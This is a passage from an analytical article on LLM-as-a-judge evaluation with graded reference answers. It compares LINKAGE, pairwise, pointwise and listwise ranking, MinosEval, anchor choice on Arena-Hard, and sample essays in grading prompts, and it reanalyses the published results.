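> Pairwise: score(*c*) = Σ *w*ⱼ × *f*(*P*₂, *q*, *c*, *r*ⱼ)
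>
> Listwise: score(*c*) = *f*(*P*₃, *q*, *c*, *R*)

In the pairwise formula, *f* is 1 if the judge prefers the candidate, −1 if it prefers the reference and 0 for a tie. The sum runs over all the references, and the weight *w*ⱼ depends on the reference's grade. The pointwise and listwise formulas have the same components and differ only in the judge's output, which is a mark from 0 to 10 for pointwise and a position for listwise.

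Pairwise scores and positions are closely related. Suppose there are *m* references with equal weights, and the candidate loses to *k* of them and beats the rest. Its pairwise score is (*m* − *k*) − *k* = *m* − 2*k*, and its position should be *k* + 1. A consistent judge would therefore rank the candidates identically with both methods. Any difference has to come from the judge handling one long prompt differently from several short ones.

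With eight references, LINKAGE takes one call per candidate, while pairwise comparison takes eight. The amount of text the judge reads falls by less, from 16 answers to nine, because each pairwise prompt contains only two answers and the LINKAGE prompt contains nine.

### The Wi-Fi and Bluetooth case

One test question was "What is wifi vs bluetooth?", and its list had four references. The best one explained that Wi-Fi usually runs through an access point, while Bluetooth usually links two devices directly. The second compared their ranges and how many devices each can connect. The third called them different standards and said that Bluetooth suits nearby devices when speed doesn't matter. The last was about headphones taking up Bluetooth bandwidth.

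The judge placed two candidates in this list. The first told owners of an Apple Watch to turn on both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on their iPhone. The second explained how to share a phone's internet connection with other devices over Bluetooth. To compare the methods, the researchers converted all their results to a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Apple Watch candidate | Connection-sharing candidate |
|---|---|---|
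| Human grade (0 to 3) | 0 | 2 |
| Pointwise score | 5 | 6 |
| Pairwise comparisons | Lost to the first three references, beat the last | Lost to the first three references, beat the last |
| Pairwise score, converted | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| LINKAGE position | 5 | 1 |
| LINKAGE score, converted | 0 | 10 |

LINKAGE judged the first candidate more accurately than the other two methods, which overrated it. That answer mentions both technologies several times without explaining how they differ, and Yang and colleagues think these matching keywords caused the overrating. The pairwise method also failed to separate the two candidates, because both beat the same references and lost to the same references.

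However, LINKAGE ranked the second candidate too high. The candidate's grade of 2 is one step below the top, so it belonged somewhere around the second reference, but the judge placed it above all four references. On the ten-point scale, 2 out of 3 is about 6.7, closer to the pointwise score of 6 than to LINKAGE's 10. Even the grade of 2 looks generous, since the candidate never compares Bluetooth with Wi-Fi and the third reference does.

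Rank correlation would not detect this error, because pointwise scoring and LINKAGE both put the second candidate above the first, as people did, so tau is 1 for both. The error matters more when somebody averages the positions to compare whole systems. *Typed-RAG* (2025), which uses LINKAGE as its main measure of answer quality, averages the reciprocals of the positions. Moving an answer from second place to first therefore raises its contribution from 1/2 to 1, while moving it from fifth to fourth raises it only from 1/5 to 1/4.

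### Results with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5

The largest test used 500 questions from ANTIQUE, a collection of questions from Yahoo! Answers. Each question has about 20 answers, which people graded from 0 to 3. A second test used 55 questions from TREC-DL, a search-engine competition, with about 100 graded passages per question. These passages are search results graded for relevance, from "irrelevant" to "perfectly relevant", so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean that a passage is a good answer. The reference lists had two answers per grade for ANTIQUE and one per grade for TREC-DL.

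The two judges were Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, both weak by later standards. This table shows Spearman's rho with the human grades. The automatic metric ROUGE-1 uses no judge, so its results are the same for both.

| Method | Mistral, ANTIQUE | Mistral, TREC-DL | GPT-3.5, ANTIQUE | GPT-3.5, TREC-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.256 | 0.306 | 0.256 | 0.306 |
| Pointwise, no references | 0.250 | 0.277 | 0.312 | 0.364 |
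| Pointwise, with references | 0.252 | 0.338 | 0.311 | 0.429 |
| Pairwise, with references | 0.213 | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.369 |
| LINKAGE, zero-shot | 0.379 | 0.354 | 0.340 | 0.432 |
| LINKAGE, few-shot | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.433 |

The fairest comparison is between zero-shot LINKAGE and the rows above it, because few-shot examples appear only in LINKAGE's results, and the published prompts for the pointwise and pairwise methods contain none. Zero-shot LINKAGE clearly leads in one of the four columns, Mistral on ANTIQUE, where it scored 0.379 and no other method exceeded 0.256. On TREC-DL, it beat pointwise scoring with references by less than 0.02 with either judge, and on ANTIQUE with GPT-3.5, it was slightly behind pairwise comparison.

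Even the one clear lead is uncertain, because in a separate experiment with Mistral on ANTIQUE, zero-shot LINKAGE reached only 0.310, which would cut the lead by more than half. The few-shot results for GPT-3.5 also don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that LINKAGE beats all the other methods by a large margin with both judges. On ANTIQUE, few-shot LINKAGE was ahead of pairwise comparison by 0.005 on Spearman's rho and behind it on Pearson's *r*, 0.369 to 0.376.

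The prompts differ in content as well as format. Both pointwise prompts included objectivity as a criterion, defined as whether the answer's information "is from provided references", even though one of them provided no references. In the version with references, a judge that took the criterion literally would mark down sound advice missing from the list. The pairwise prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict. LINKAGE's prompt listed no criteria and asked only for the position. Given how much prompt wording mattered in the tests by Shi and colleagues, some of the differences in the table may have little to do with ranking.

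### Finding the best answer and ordering the rest

The third test used 50 questions from WebGLM, a dataset of long answers based on web pages. GPT-3.5 wrote two candidates for each question and Mistral wrote the third, and one person with a computer science degree graded all three. Because the dataset has only one good answer per question, language models wrote the rest of each reference list. With Mistral as the judge, the methods found the best answer, or both the best and the worst, on this many questions:

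| Method | Best answer found | Best and worst both found |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 21 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| BLEU | 25 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Pointwise, with references | 23 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Pairwise, with references | 27 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| LINKAGE | 38 of 50 | 17 of 50 |

LINKAGE found the best of the three answers on 38 of the 50 questions, far more often than the other methods. But it also identified the worst answer on only 17 of those 38. Guessing between the two remaining answers would be right about half the time, so LINKAGE apparently couldn't order them. BLEU found the best answer on only 25 questions, but it also identified the worst on 22 of them. With 50 questions and one annotator, these results are rough, but a method that is good at finding the best answer may still be poor at ranking the rest.

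### Drawing the references again

The lists for ANTIQUE and TREC-DL were random samples from the graded answers, so Yang and colleagues drew them three times and repeated the tests. They also ran the judges at a temperature of 0.8, which makes a model's output vary between runs. LINKAGE used few-shot examples throughout. These are the average rhos, with the lowest and highest of the three in brackets.

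| Judge and dataset | Pointwise, with references | Pairwise, with references | LINKAGE, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ANTIQUE | 0.20 (0.18–0.25) | 0.21 (0.21–0.22) | 0.41 (0.41–0.42) |
| Mistral, TREC-DL | 0.35 (0.34–0.36) | 0.29 (0.28–0.30) | 0.46 (0.45–0.47) |
| GPT-3.5, ANTIQUE | 0.32 (0.31–0.33) | 0.34 (0.34–0.35) | 0.33 (0.31–0.35) |
| GPT-3.5, TREC-DL | 0.39 (0.28–0.45) | 0.36 (0.35–0.37) | 0.41 (0.39–0.43) |

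With Mistral, the choice of references made little difference compared with LINKAGE's lead, but with GPT-3.5 it mattered about as much as the choice of method. On ANTIQUE, pairwise comparison averaged 0.343 and few-shot LINKAGE averaged 0.334, but the main results put LINKAGE ahead because they used the best of its three draws of references.

On TREC-DL with GPT-3.5, pointwise scoring with references beat few-shot LINKAGE in two of three draws. LINKAGE has the higher average only because pointwise scoring got 0.2777 in the other draw. That result may be a copying error, since the same figure appears in the main results as the tau for GPT-3.5 without references on ANTIQUE. Without that result, pointwise scoring averages 0.44, compared with LINKAGE's 0.41.

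So the evidence from 2024 is strong for LINKAGE with few-shot examples and a small judge, and weak for a somewhat better one.

### Ranking all the candidates together

A year later, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MinosEval*, used graded answers differently and retested LINKAGE with GPT-4o, a much stronger judge. MinosEval first has a language model decide whether a question is factual. For factual questions, the model extracts the key points from a reference answer. A small separate model then estimates, for each key point, the probability *e* that the candidate supports it and the probability *d* that the candidate contradicts it. With *K* key points, the candidate's score is the average difference:

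> score(*c*) = Σ (*e* − *d*) / *K*

For non-factoid questions, the model writes five sample answers, labeled excellent, good, fair, poor and bad. The judge then gets the question, a reference answer, the five samples and all the candidates in one prompt, and ranks the candidates from best to worst. The samples only show what each level of quality looks like, and the judge doesn't place candidates between them. For six candidates, this takes three calls: one to classify the question, one to write the samples and one to rank. LINKAGE would need one call to write a list and six to place the candidates.

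The retest covered two new sets of Chinese questions, with six models' answers to each, and small samples of two to four answers per question from ANTIQUE and TREC-DL. Plain listwise ranking is the simplest way to rank the candidates together. The judge sees one reference answer and all the candidates, but no graded samples. The rhos were:

| Method | AlignBench (Chinese, 683 questions) | GaokaoBench (Chinese, 405 questions) | ANTIQUE | TREC-DL |
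|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.414 | 0.386 | 0.560 | 0.603 |
| Pairwise | 0.479 | 0.549 | 0.689 | 0.699 |
| LINKAGE | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.577 | 0.723 |
| Plain listwise | 0.515 | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.730 |
| MinosEval | 0.549 | 0.658 | 0.688 | 0.696 |

On all four datasets, LINKAGE beat pointwise scoring but did worse than plain listwise ranking. It lost to listwise ranking by 0.20 on GaokaoBench, which consists of questions from China's college entrance exam, by 0.11 on ANTIQUE, and by 0.08 on AlignBench. The difference on TREC-DL was too small to mean much.

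The retest did not exactly repeat the 2024 tests. LINKAGE's list had five references, the printed prompt has no few-shot examples, and the candidates were different. With only two to four answers per question, often of obviously different quality, the correlations for ANTIQUE and TREC-DL are much higher than in 2024 and can't be compared with the earlier ones.

The standard rankings for the two Chinese sets are a consensus reached from separate rankings by three students and GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues report that the human annotators changed 98% of GPT-4o's rankings, but swapping two of six answers is enough to count as a change. The final order may still lean toward GPT-4o's original rankings, which could favor methods that use GPT-4o as the judge in a similar way. But this can't fully explain why LINKAGE trailed, because it also trailed by 0.11 on ANTIQUE, where people assigned the grades.

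### What the graded samples add

MinosEval's overall lead over plain listwise ranking is small, and on TREC-DL it was behind. The results for non-factoid questions are more informative, because there MinosEval is essentially plain listwise ranking with five graded samples added:

| Non-factoid questions from | LINKAGE | Plain listwise | MinosEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | 0.483 | 0.534 | 0.582 |
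| GaokaoBench | 0.520 | 0.767 | 0.811 |
| ANTIQUE | Not reported | 0.685 | 0.759 |

The samples added between 0.04 and 0.07. This is better evidence for graded answers than the 2024 comparison, because the judge performs the same task in both conditions. LINKAGE also used graded answers and did worse than plain listwise ranking, but the problem seems to come from placing candidates one at a time rather than from the graded answers.

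MinosEval and plain listwise ranking scored almost the same on ANTIQUE overall. MinosEval led by 0.07 on the non-factoid questions, which make up four-fifths of the total. On the factoid questions, the published averages imply that its key-point scoring reached only about 0.4, while plain listwise ranking reached about 0.69.

Fan and colleagues also tested the two parts of MinosEval separately on AlignBench. Using key-point scoring for every question gave a rho of 0.300, and ranking all the candidates together with graded samples gave 0.540. Rho rose to 0.549 when the model chose between the two methods by question type, and to 0.574 when people chose. The model's choice therefore added only 0.009 to ranking with graded samples, while the graded samples had added 0.025 to plain listwise ranking.

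Replacing GPT-4o with other models lowered MinosEval's result to 0.527 with DeepSeek-V2.5, 0.496 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.499 with GPT-3.5. Even with GPT-3.5, MinosEval did better than LINKAGE with GPT-4o, so the method made more difference than the judge model on this dataset.

### Do ties explain LINKAGE's results?

LINKAGE's judge places each candidate in the list separately, so it can give two candidates the same position even if one is clearly better. A judge that ranks all the candidates in one prompt has to put one of them first.

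Such ties must have been common in the retest. The judge placed each of six candidates in one of six positions, so avoiding ties would require every candidate to land in a different position. With random placement, this would happen on only 6!/6⁶ = 1.5% of the questions, and one pair in six would be tied. A real judge uses some positions more than others, which produces more ties. The human rankings had no ties. Fan and colleagues had the judge score to two decimal places in the pointwise method and compare tied answers again in the pairwise method, but they describe no such step for LINKAGE.

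A rough calculation shows how many ties it would take to explain the gap. Suppose LINKAGE orders the untied pairs as well as plain listwise ranking does, and ties add nothing to tau on average. If a share *t* of the pairs is tied, then

> tau(LINKAGE) = (1 − *t*) × tau(plain listwise)

On AlignBench, the two taus were 0.358 and 0.415, so *t* would have to be 14%, compared with 16% on ANTIQUE and 32% on GaokaoBench. The true figures would have to be somewhat higher, because tied candidates are usually close in quality and hard to order in any format.

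Tie rates of this size are realistic. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova et al., 2026) had three judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, score 15,406 answers using five judging formats. In the format most like LINKAGE, the judge compared each candidate with one fixed answer and chose among five verdicts, from much better to much worse. Two candidates picked at random got the same verdict 26% to 37% of the time. The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie rates and the choice of judge for less than 1%, so a better judge probably wouldn't remove LINKAGE's ties.

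Tau-b can hide the effect of the judge's ties because it takes them out of the calculation, although anyone who has to pick one answer must still choose between the tied ones at random. In the same study, an accept-or-reject verdict had the highest tau-b of the five formats with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.55) but the lowest tau-a (0.22). The LINKAGE and MinosEval studies report only "Kendall's tau". If they used tau-b, ties would have lowered LINKAGE's tau less than the calculation above assumes, and other factors would have to explain more of the gap.

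### Can the judge tell tied answers apart?

Ties matter only if the judge could have ordered the tied answers correctly. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5 first scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, then compared the two directly. Landesberg checked both results against quality scores from an earlier project.

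| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, with ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although their stored scores differed. When it compared those answers directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not show. A scale of 0 to 100 did not prevent these ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. Scoring to two decimal places, as in Fan and colleagues' pointwise tests, may not have prevented many ties either.

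Other results count against ties as the main explanation. When Landesberg had judges choose the best of four answers by comparing every pair, they chose worse than when they scored each answer separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Gondara and colleagues also tested a tournament in which the judge compared all the candidates for a question with each other. Only 4% to 7% of random pairs ended up with equal scores, yet tau-a was slightly lower than with the fixed answer for all three judges (0.30 versus 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Position bias was part of the reason, because the first candidate on the list always appeared first in the prompt. One judge, Nemotron, picked that candidate as the best of four in 67.5% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The study's standard was a set of GPT-4 scores that people had not checked.

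TREC-DL doesn't fit the explanation well either. LINKAGE's positions should produce ties there too, but its tau was 0.656, almost the same as the 0.658 for plain listwise ranking. The passages may differ so much in quality that few share a position, or 55 questions may be too few to reveal a gap. Ties could still account for much of LINKAGE's deficit on the other three datasets, but listwise ranking may also do better there because it lets the judge compare the candidates directly. Neither the 2024 tests nor the retest separates these two effects.

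One way to separate them would be to break LINKAGE's ties without showing the judge two candidates at once. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. The average position uses all of them:

> average position = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability the judge gives to position *k*. Suppose the judge gives position 2 a probability of 60% for each of two candidates. If the other 40% is on position 1 for one candidate and position 3 for the other, their averages are 1.6 and 2.4, which breaks the tie. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging works for ordinary scores, often identifying the better answer when two answers had the same most likely score. If averaging positions let LINKAGE match plain listwise ranking, ties would be the likely cause of the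 gap. If LINKAGE stayed behind, listwise ranking's advantage would more likely come from showing the judge the candidates side by side.

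## Which mix of quality levels works best?

LINKAGE can distinguish two candidates only if a reference falls between them, so the number of ties depends partly on which references are in the list. A short calculation shows how much this could matter, though it does not come from any of the studies and assumes a judge that never makes a mistake.

The references divide the candidates into bins: those better than the best reference, those between the best and the second best, and so on down. If the bins hold shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the candidates, two random candidates land in the same bin with probability Σ *p*². The chance that the list separates them is therefore:

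> separation = 1 − Σ *p*²

| References | Shares of candidates | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Four, evenly spaced | Five of 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Eight, evenly spaced | Nine of 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Four, all in the top tenth | One of 0.90, four of 0.025 | 0.19 |
| One, in the middle | Two of 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One, just inside the top tenth | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.18 |

Four excellent references separate few more pairs of candidates than one does, because nearly all the candidates are worse than all four. A single reference works best when half of the candidates are better than it.

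Whether the references are evenly spaced depends on the candidates too. The four references about concentration range from sensible advice to an insult, but a modern chatbot would rarely write anything as bad as the last two. Suppose 45% of candidates beat the first reference, 45% fall between the first and the second, and 10% fall between the second and the third. The separation is then 0.59, and deleting the two worst references doesn't change it. Those two might still help a real judge by showing what a low rank means, which the formula doesn't account for.

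### Four lists compared

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested LINKAGE with different lists of reference answers, using Mistral 7B as the judge and the same candidates for every list. In the table below, each digit is the grade of one reference, so 3210 is a list of four answers, one from each grade. The results are Spearman correlations (rho) with the human grades.

| Dataset | List | Zero-shot | Three few-shot examples |
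|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | 3210 | 0.260 | 0.297 |
| ANTIQUE | 33321000 | 0.326 | 0.348 |
| ANTIQUE | 33221100 | 0.229 | 0.272 |
| ANTIQUE | 32221110 | 0.292 | 0.297 |
| TREC-DL | 3210 | 0.275 | 0.348 |
| TREC-DL | 33321000 | 0.258 | 0.342 |
| TREC-DL | 33221100 | 0.276 | 0.363 |
| TREC-DL | 32221110 | 0.270 | 0.344 |

The best mix of grades differed between TREC-DL and ANTIQUE, although Yang and colleagues conclude that an even mix always gives the best results. On TREC-DL, the even list 33221100 came first, but its zero-shot lead over 3210 was only 0.001. On ANTIQUE, 33221100 came last, and the best list was 33321000, which takes most of its answers from the highest and lowest grades.

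They also conclude that longer lists help on ANTIQUE, where the answers are noisier, and hurt on TREC-DL, where the extra text burdens the judge. But with the even lists, going from 3210 to 33221100 lowered rho on ANTIQUE and raised it slightly on TREC-DL. Swapping the labels of 33321000 and 33221100 in the ANTIQUE half of the table would make it fit both conclusions, so a labelling error is possible, but the published figures don't confirm it.

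These results are comparable only with each other. LINKAGE's main test on ANTIQUE also used the list 33221100 with Mistral and got a zero-shot rho of 0.379. A separate experiment got 0.310, and this one got 0.229. Rho for the same kind of list therefore varied by 0.15 between experiments, which is more than the 0.10 difference between the best and worst lists in this one.

The separation formula also gives little reason to expect such a large effect. All four lists contain every grade, so there is always a reference between two candidates whose grades differ by 2 or 3. Only candidates from neighbouring grades can end up level. If quality varies at random within each grade, and the list has *a* references from the higher grade and *b* from the lower one, the chance that none of them falls between the two candidates is:

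> 1 / ((*a* + 1)(*b* + 1))

This is 1/4 with one reference from each grade and 1/9 with two from each. Given the mix of grades in ANTIQUE, a perfect judge would separate 87% of the pairs with different grades using 3210, 91% using 33321000, 94% using 33221100 and 95% using 32221110. The list that did best in practice, 33321000, ranks third of the four by this measure.

Either the mix affected how many mistakes Mistral made, or the differences are partly noise. The published prompt may have caused some mistakes, because its instruction is to answer 5 for a candidate worse than "all four references", which would be wrong for a list of eight if the researchers left the wording unchanged. The experiment is weak evidence for any particular mix.

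### Lists written by language models

Most questions have no human-graded answers, so Yang and colleagues also tested lists that language models wrote. In one version, a model rewrote a single top-grade human answer so that the whole list would have the same machine-written style, and other models then wrote three worse answers. In the other version, GPT-4 wrote the best answer without a human answer to start from.

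The prompt for the worse answers specified very large gaps in quality and included three examples. In one example, the question is why water doesn't fall off a round Earth. The best answer explains gravity at some length, the second explains it briefly, the third is "Same reason the people don't", and the last is about carbon dioxide dissolving in raindrops.

With few-shot examples, LINKAGE achieved these rhos:

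| Judge and dataset | Human-graded list | One human answer, rewritten | No human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ANTIQUE | 0.420 | 0.471 | 0.435 |
| Mistral, TREC-DL | 0.473 | 0.462 | 0.464 |
| GPT-3.5, ANTIQUE | 0.354 | 0.335 | 0.404 |
| GPT-3.5, TREC-DL | 0.433 | 0.485 | 0.470 |

The model-written lists beat the human-graded ones in five of eight comparisons, even though each human-graded figure comes from the best of three random draws. Without few-shot examples, Mistral did better with the model-written lists on TREC-DL but worse on ANTIQUE.

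One likely reason is that the levels in a model-written list are further apart. Human grades are noisy, as the Wi-Fi example showed, so a random draw can put a strong grade-2 answer below a weak grade-3 one and mislead the judge about what counts as better. When one prompt produces all the lower levels, their order is usually obvious. The common style may help too, since the judge can't mistake a difference between human and machine writing for a difference in quality.

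GPT-4 was also much stronger than either judge, so its answers may have given them information they lacked. The study didn't test these explanations separately. MinosEval's five graded samples, which also improved agreement, came from a language model too.

Yang and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison with only one top-grade human answer, which should separate few candidates according to the formula. With GPT-3.5, rho was about 0.03 lower on both datasets than with the whole list. With Mistral, it rose from 0.213 to 0.234 on ANTIQUE and from 0.297 to 0.366 on TREC-DL. Rho may understate the harm, because questions on which every candidate gets the same verdict usually drop out of the average.

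### One fixed model for every comparison

Researchers have studied the choice of a single reference much more thoroughly for benchmarks that rank whole models. To avoid comparing every pair of models, these benchmarks compare each model with a fixed one, called the anchor, whose answer to each question serves as the reference. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests that used a GPT-4 version from March 2023 as its anchor.

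In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as anchors on the 750 requests in a newer version of Arena-Hard. Five judges also compared every pair of models, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers checked each anchor-based ranking against the same judge's ranking from all pairs and against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers.

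The table shows five of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column is the share of cases in which two models got different verdicts when each was compared with the anchor on the same request.

| Anchor | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking | Different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
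| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |

Models of middling quality generally made the best anchors. The best model in the group, o3, was the worst anchor for all five judges by both standards. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests gave little information about how the others compare. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, had the opposite problem.

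This matches the formula. If the judge only decides who wins, an anchor that beats half of the models separates 50% of pairs, and any other anchor separates fewer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues derive the same limit, which their judges could exceed by also distinguishing clear wins from slight ones.

The evidence against strong anchors is more consistent than the evidence against weak ones. With the two GPT-OSS models as judges, Llama 4 Maverick was a better anchor than average. But when the researchers repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the old and weak Falcon 40B was the worst anchor, with a tau of 0.600, while Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best, at 0.964.

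Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. When the judges compared all pairs, their agreement with the human ranking varied from 0.33 to 0.51. Changing the anchor shifted a single judge's agreement by 0.16 to 0.30, or by 0.13 to 0.20 when o3 was excluded as an anchor. The main practical lesson is to avoid using the strongest model as the anchor. The order of the anchors in the middle is much less certain.

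A poor anchor also leaves fewer requests that help distinguish two models. Suppose one model beats another on 55% of the requests where their verdicts differ. A test needs 617 such requests to detect this difference with 80% probability. Getting that many takes about 1,372 requests in total with o3 as the anchor and about 1,012 with the best anchor, but the benchmark has only 750.

An evaluator can find bad anchors with few requests, since ten were enough to predict fairly accurately how often each anchor would separate the models. Using several anchors also helps, but avoiding the strongest one may matter more. With DeepSeek-V3, a randomly chosen anchor had an average tau of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, 0.10 higher than o3's.

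Earlier results are compatible with this. *WildBench* (2024) tried several anchors and got the best agreement with human rankings from Claude Haiku, the smallest model in its family. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models in two ways, by comparing them with each other and by comparing each one with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, switching to the GPT-4 anchor lowered rho with the human ranking from 0.94 to 0.93 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and from 0.93 to 0.90 when Llama 3.1 70B was. With GPT-4o as the judge, the difference was less than 0.01. A reasonable anchor therefore saves most of the judge calls with little loss of accuracy.

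Gao and colleagues also found that agreement fell sharply when they counted only pairs of models with similar human ratings. An anchor of middling quality for a broad group of models may be too weak for comparing such pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger anchor when all the models are strong.

All of these results concern the ranking of models, where errors on single answers partly cancel out. They support using a reference close to the candidates in quality, but they don't show how well such a reference would work for choosing between two answers to a single question.

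### A sample answer for each score

Teachers often mark essays using sample essays, one for each score. An evaluator can put the same samples in a judge's prompt. Educational studies usually call them few-shot examples, but when they answer the same question as the candidate, they are also graded reference answers.

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, tested this with GPT-OSS-120B on 1,500 stories by American pupils in sixth, seventh and eighth grade. The sixth-graders read a story about a babysitter who frees a boy stuck between a washing machine and a dryer, and had to retell it from another character's point of view. The sample that scored 0 copies the opening of the original. The one that scored 1 only summarises the events, and the one that scored 4 adds dialogue, humour and a scene with the boy's mother.

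The researchers tested a short prompt and a much more detailed one, both containing the official rubric, each with and without five samples. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point error as four times as serious as a one-point error.

| Prompt | Weighted kappa, grades 6, 7 and 8 | Rho, grades 6, 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.63, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.74, 0.73, 0.72 |
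| Short, with samples | 0.70, 0.69, 0.71 | 0.76, 0.75, 0.76 |
| Detailed | 0.68, 0.73, 0.71 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.75 |
| Detailed, with samples and reasons | 0.81, 0.85, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.86, 0.89 |

In the short prompt, the samples raised kappa by 0.06 to 0.07 and rho by 0.02 to 0.05. The gains were much larger in the detailed prompt, where each sample came with a written explanation of its score. Two trained people still agreed with each other more closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.96.

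Xiong and colleagues suggest that their detailed design helped because it provides better criteria for choosing samples. Better selection can't explain the sixth-grade results, since both prompts contain the same five essays. It's more likely that the written reasons helped, or the detailed instructions may have made the samples easier to use. No prompt combined the detailed instructions with samples that lacked reasons, so the study can't separate these two explanations.

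The samples also brought the judge's scores closer to the human distribution. The detailed prompt with samples came closest, though all the prompts produced too many scores of 2. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which tested LLM grading in a bioinformatics course, found that graded examples alone made the judge too lenient, a rubric alone made it too strict, and using both worked best.

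If the aim is only to correct a judge's severity, the samples don't have to be in the prompt. An evaluator can have the judge score essays that people have already marked, then use the differences to adjust its other scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two judges with equally good correlations could differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. However, correcting only for severity cannot improve rho.

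### Samples that resemble the candidate

An even spread of scores may not be the best choice if the evaluator can select new samples for every candidate. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, had GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1-preview mark short student answers. The prompt contained no graded answers, five random ones to the same question, or the five whose text was most similar to the candidate. GPT-4o's scores had these Pearson correlations with the human ones:

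| Dataset | No graded answers | Five random | Five most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (computer science) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| SAF (computer networks) | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| SciEntsBank (school science) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Similar answers beat random ones in eight of the nine combinations of judge and dataset. The exception was o1-preview on SAF, where the test used only 200 answers.

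These large gains may not all come from better judging. Students often give nearly identical short answers, so the judge may only have had to repeat the score of a matching one. A close match would be much harder to find on an open question. The study doesn't compare the judge with a program that copies the score of the most similar answer. It also reports one correlation per dataset, and if that pools different questions, the samples may have helped partly by showing how strictly people marked each question.

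### Does the judge copy the scores it sees?

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on copying. Three judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 10B and Llama 3.1 405B, scored 98 health research papers from 1 to 4. The prompt included a suggested score, and the researchers tried all four possible suggestions. The judge's score matched the suggestion in 31.89% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32.

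A judge that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score would match one of the four, or 25%. The actual rate is only 7 points higher, so these judges didn't automatically copy the suggestions. But the correlation shows that the suggestions influenced the judges.

When the prompt suggested the human score, Llama 3.1 405B's exact agreement with people rose from 64% to 84%. This suggests that judges follow a plausible suggestion more readily than an implausible one. Most of the papers had human scores near 3, so suggestions of 1 or 2 would often have looked wrong. The increase doesn't show better judgment, because the prompt contained the correct score.

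The suggestions also affected the judges' reasons. When a suggestion led a judge to correct a score that had been too low, the judge's review usually mentioned more strengths and fewer weaknesses than before. A detailed justification is therefore poor evidence that the judge reached its score independently.

A sample essay's score belongs to a different answer, so it should influence the judge less than a score suggested for the candidate itself. The risk that the judge copies the sample's score is probably greatest when the sample closely resembles the candidate, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The copied score would be right for a true match but wrong if the candidate looked similar and contained a crucial mistake.

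## Do few-shot examples of judging help?

Few-shot examples usually come from other questions, so they can't show a judge what a good answer to the candidate's question looks like, as marked answers to that question can. The examples can still show three other things.

The simplest thing examples can show a judge is the output format. A small model asked for only a number may write a paragraph instead, and a program that reads the verdicts may then find no score. Examples can also show how to use the scale. An instruction to score "from 0 to 10" doesn't specify whether an ordinary answer deserves a 5 or an 8. If the verdicts in the examples come from people, they can also convey the raters' standard, which is often hard to put into words.

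Only the last of these is likely to help a judge rank answers correctly. A clearer format recovers lost verdicts, and better use of the scale can raise kappa without changing rho.

Examples can also mislead a judge. It may copy the reasoning in an example when the case at hand needs a different argument. It may favor the verdict that is most common in the examples, for instance choosing the first answer because it won in three of four. The last example may influence it more than the first. Examples also lengthen the prompt, which raises the cost of every call and may make the judge less likely to follow its instructions.

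### Consistency and agreement

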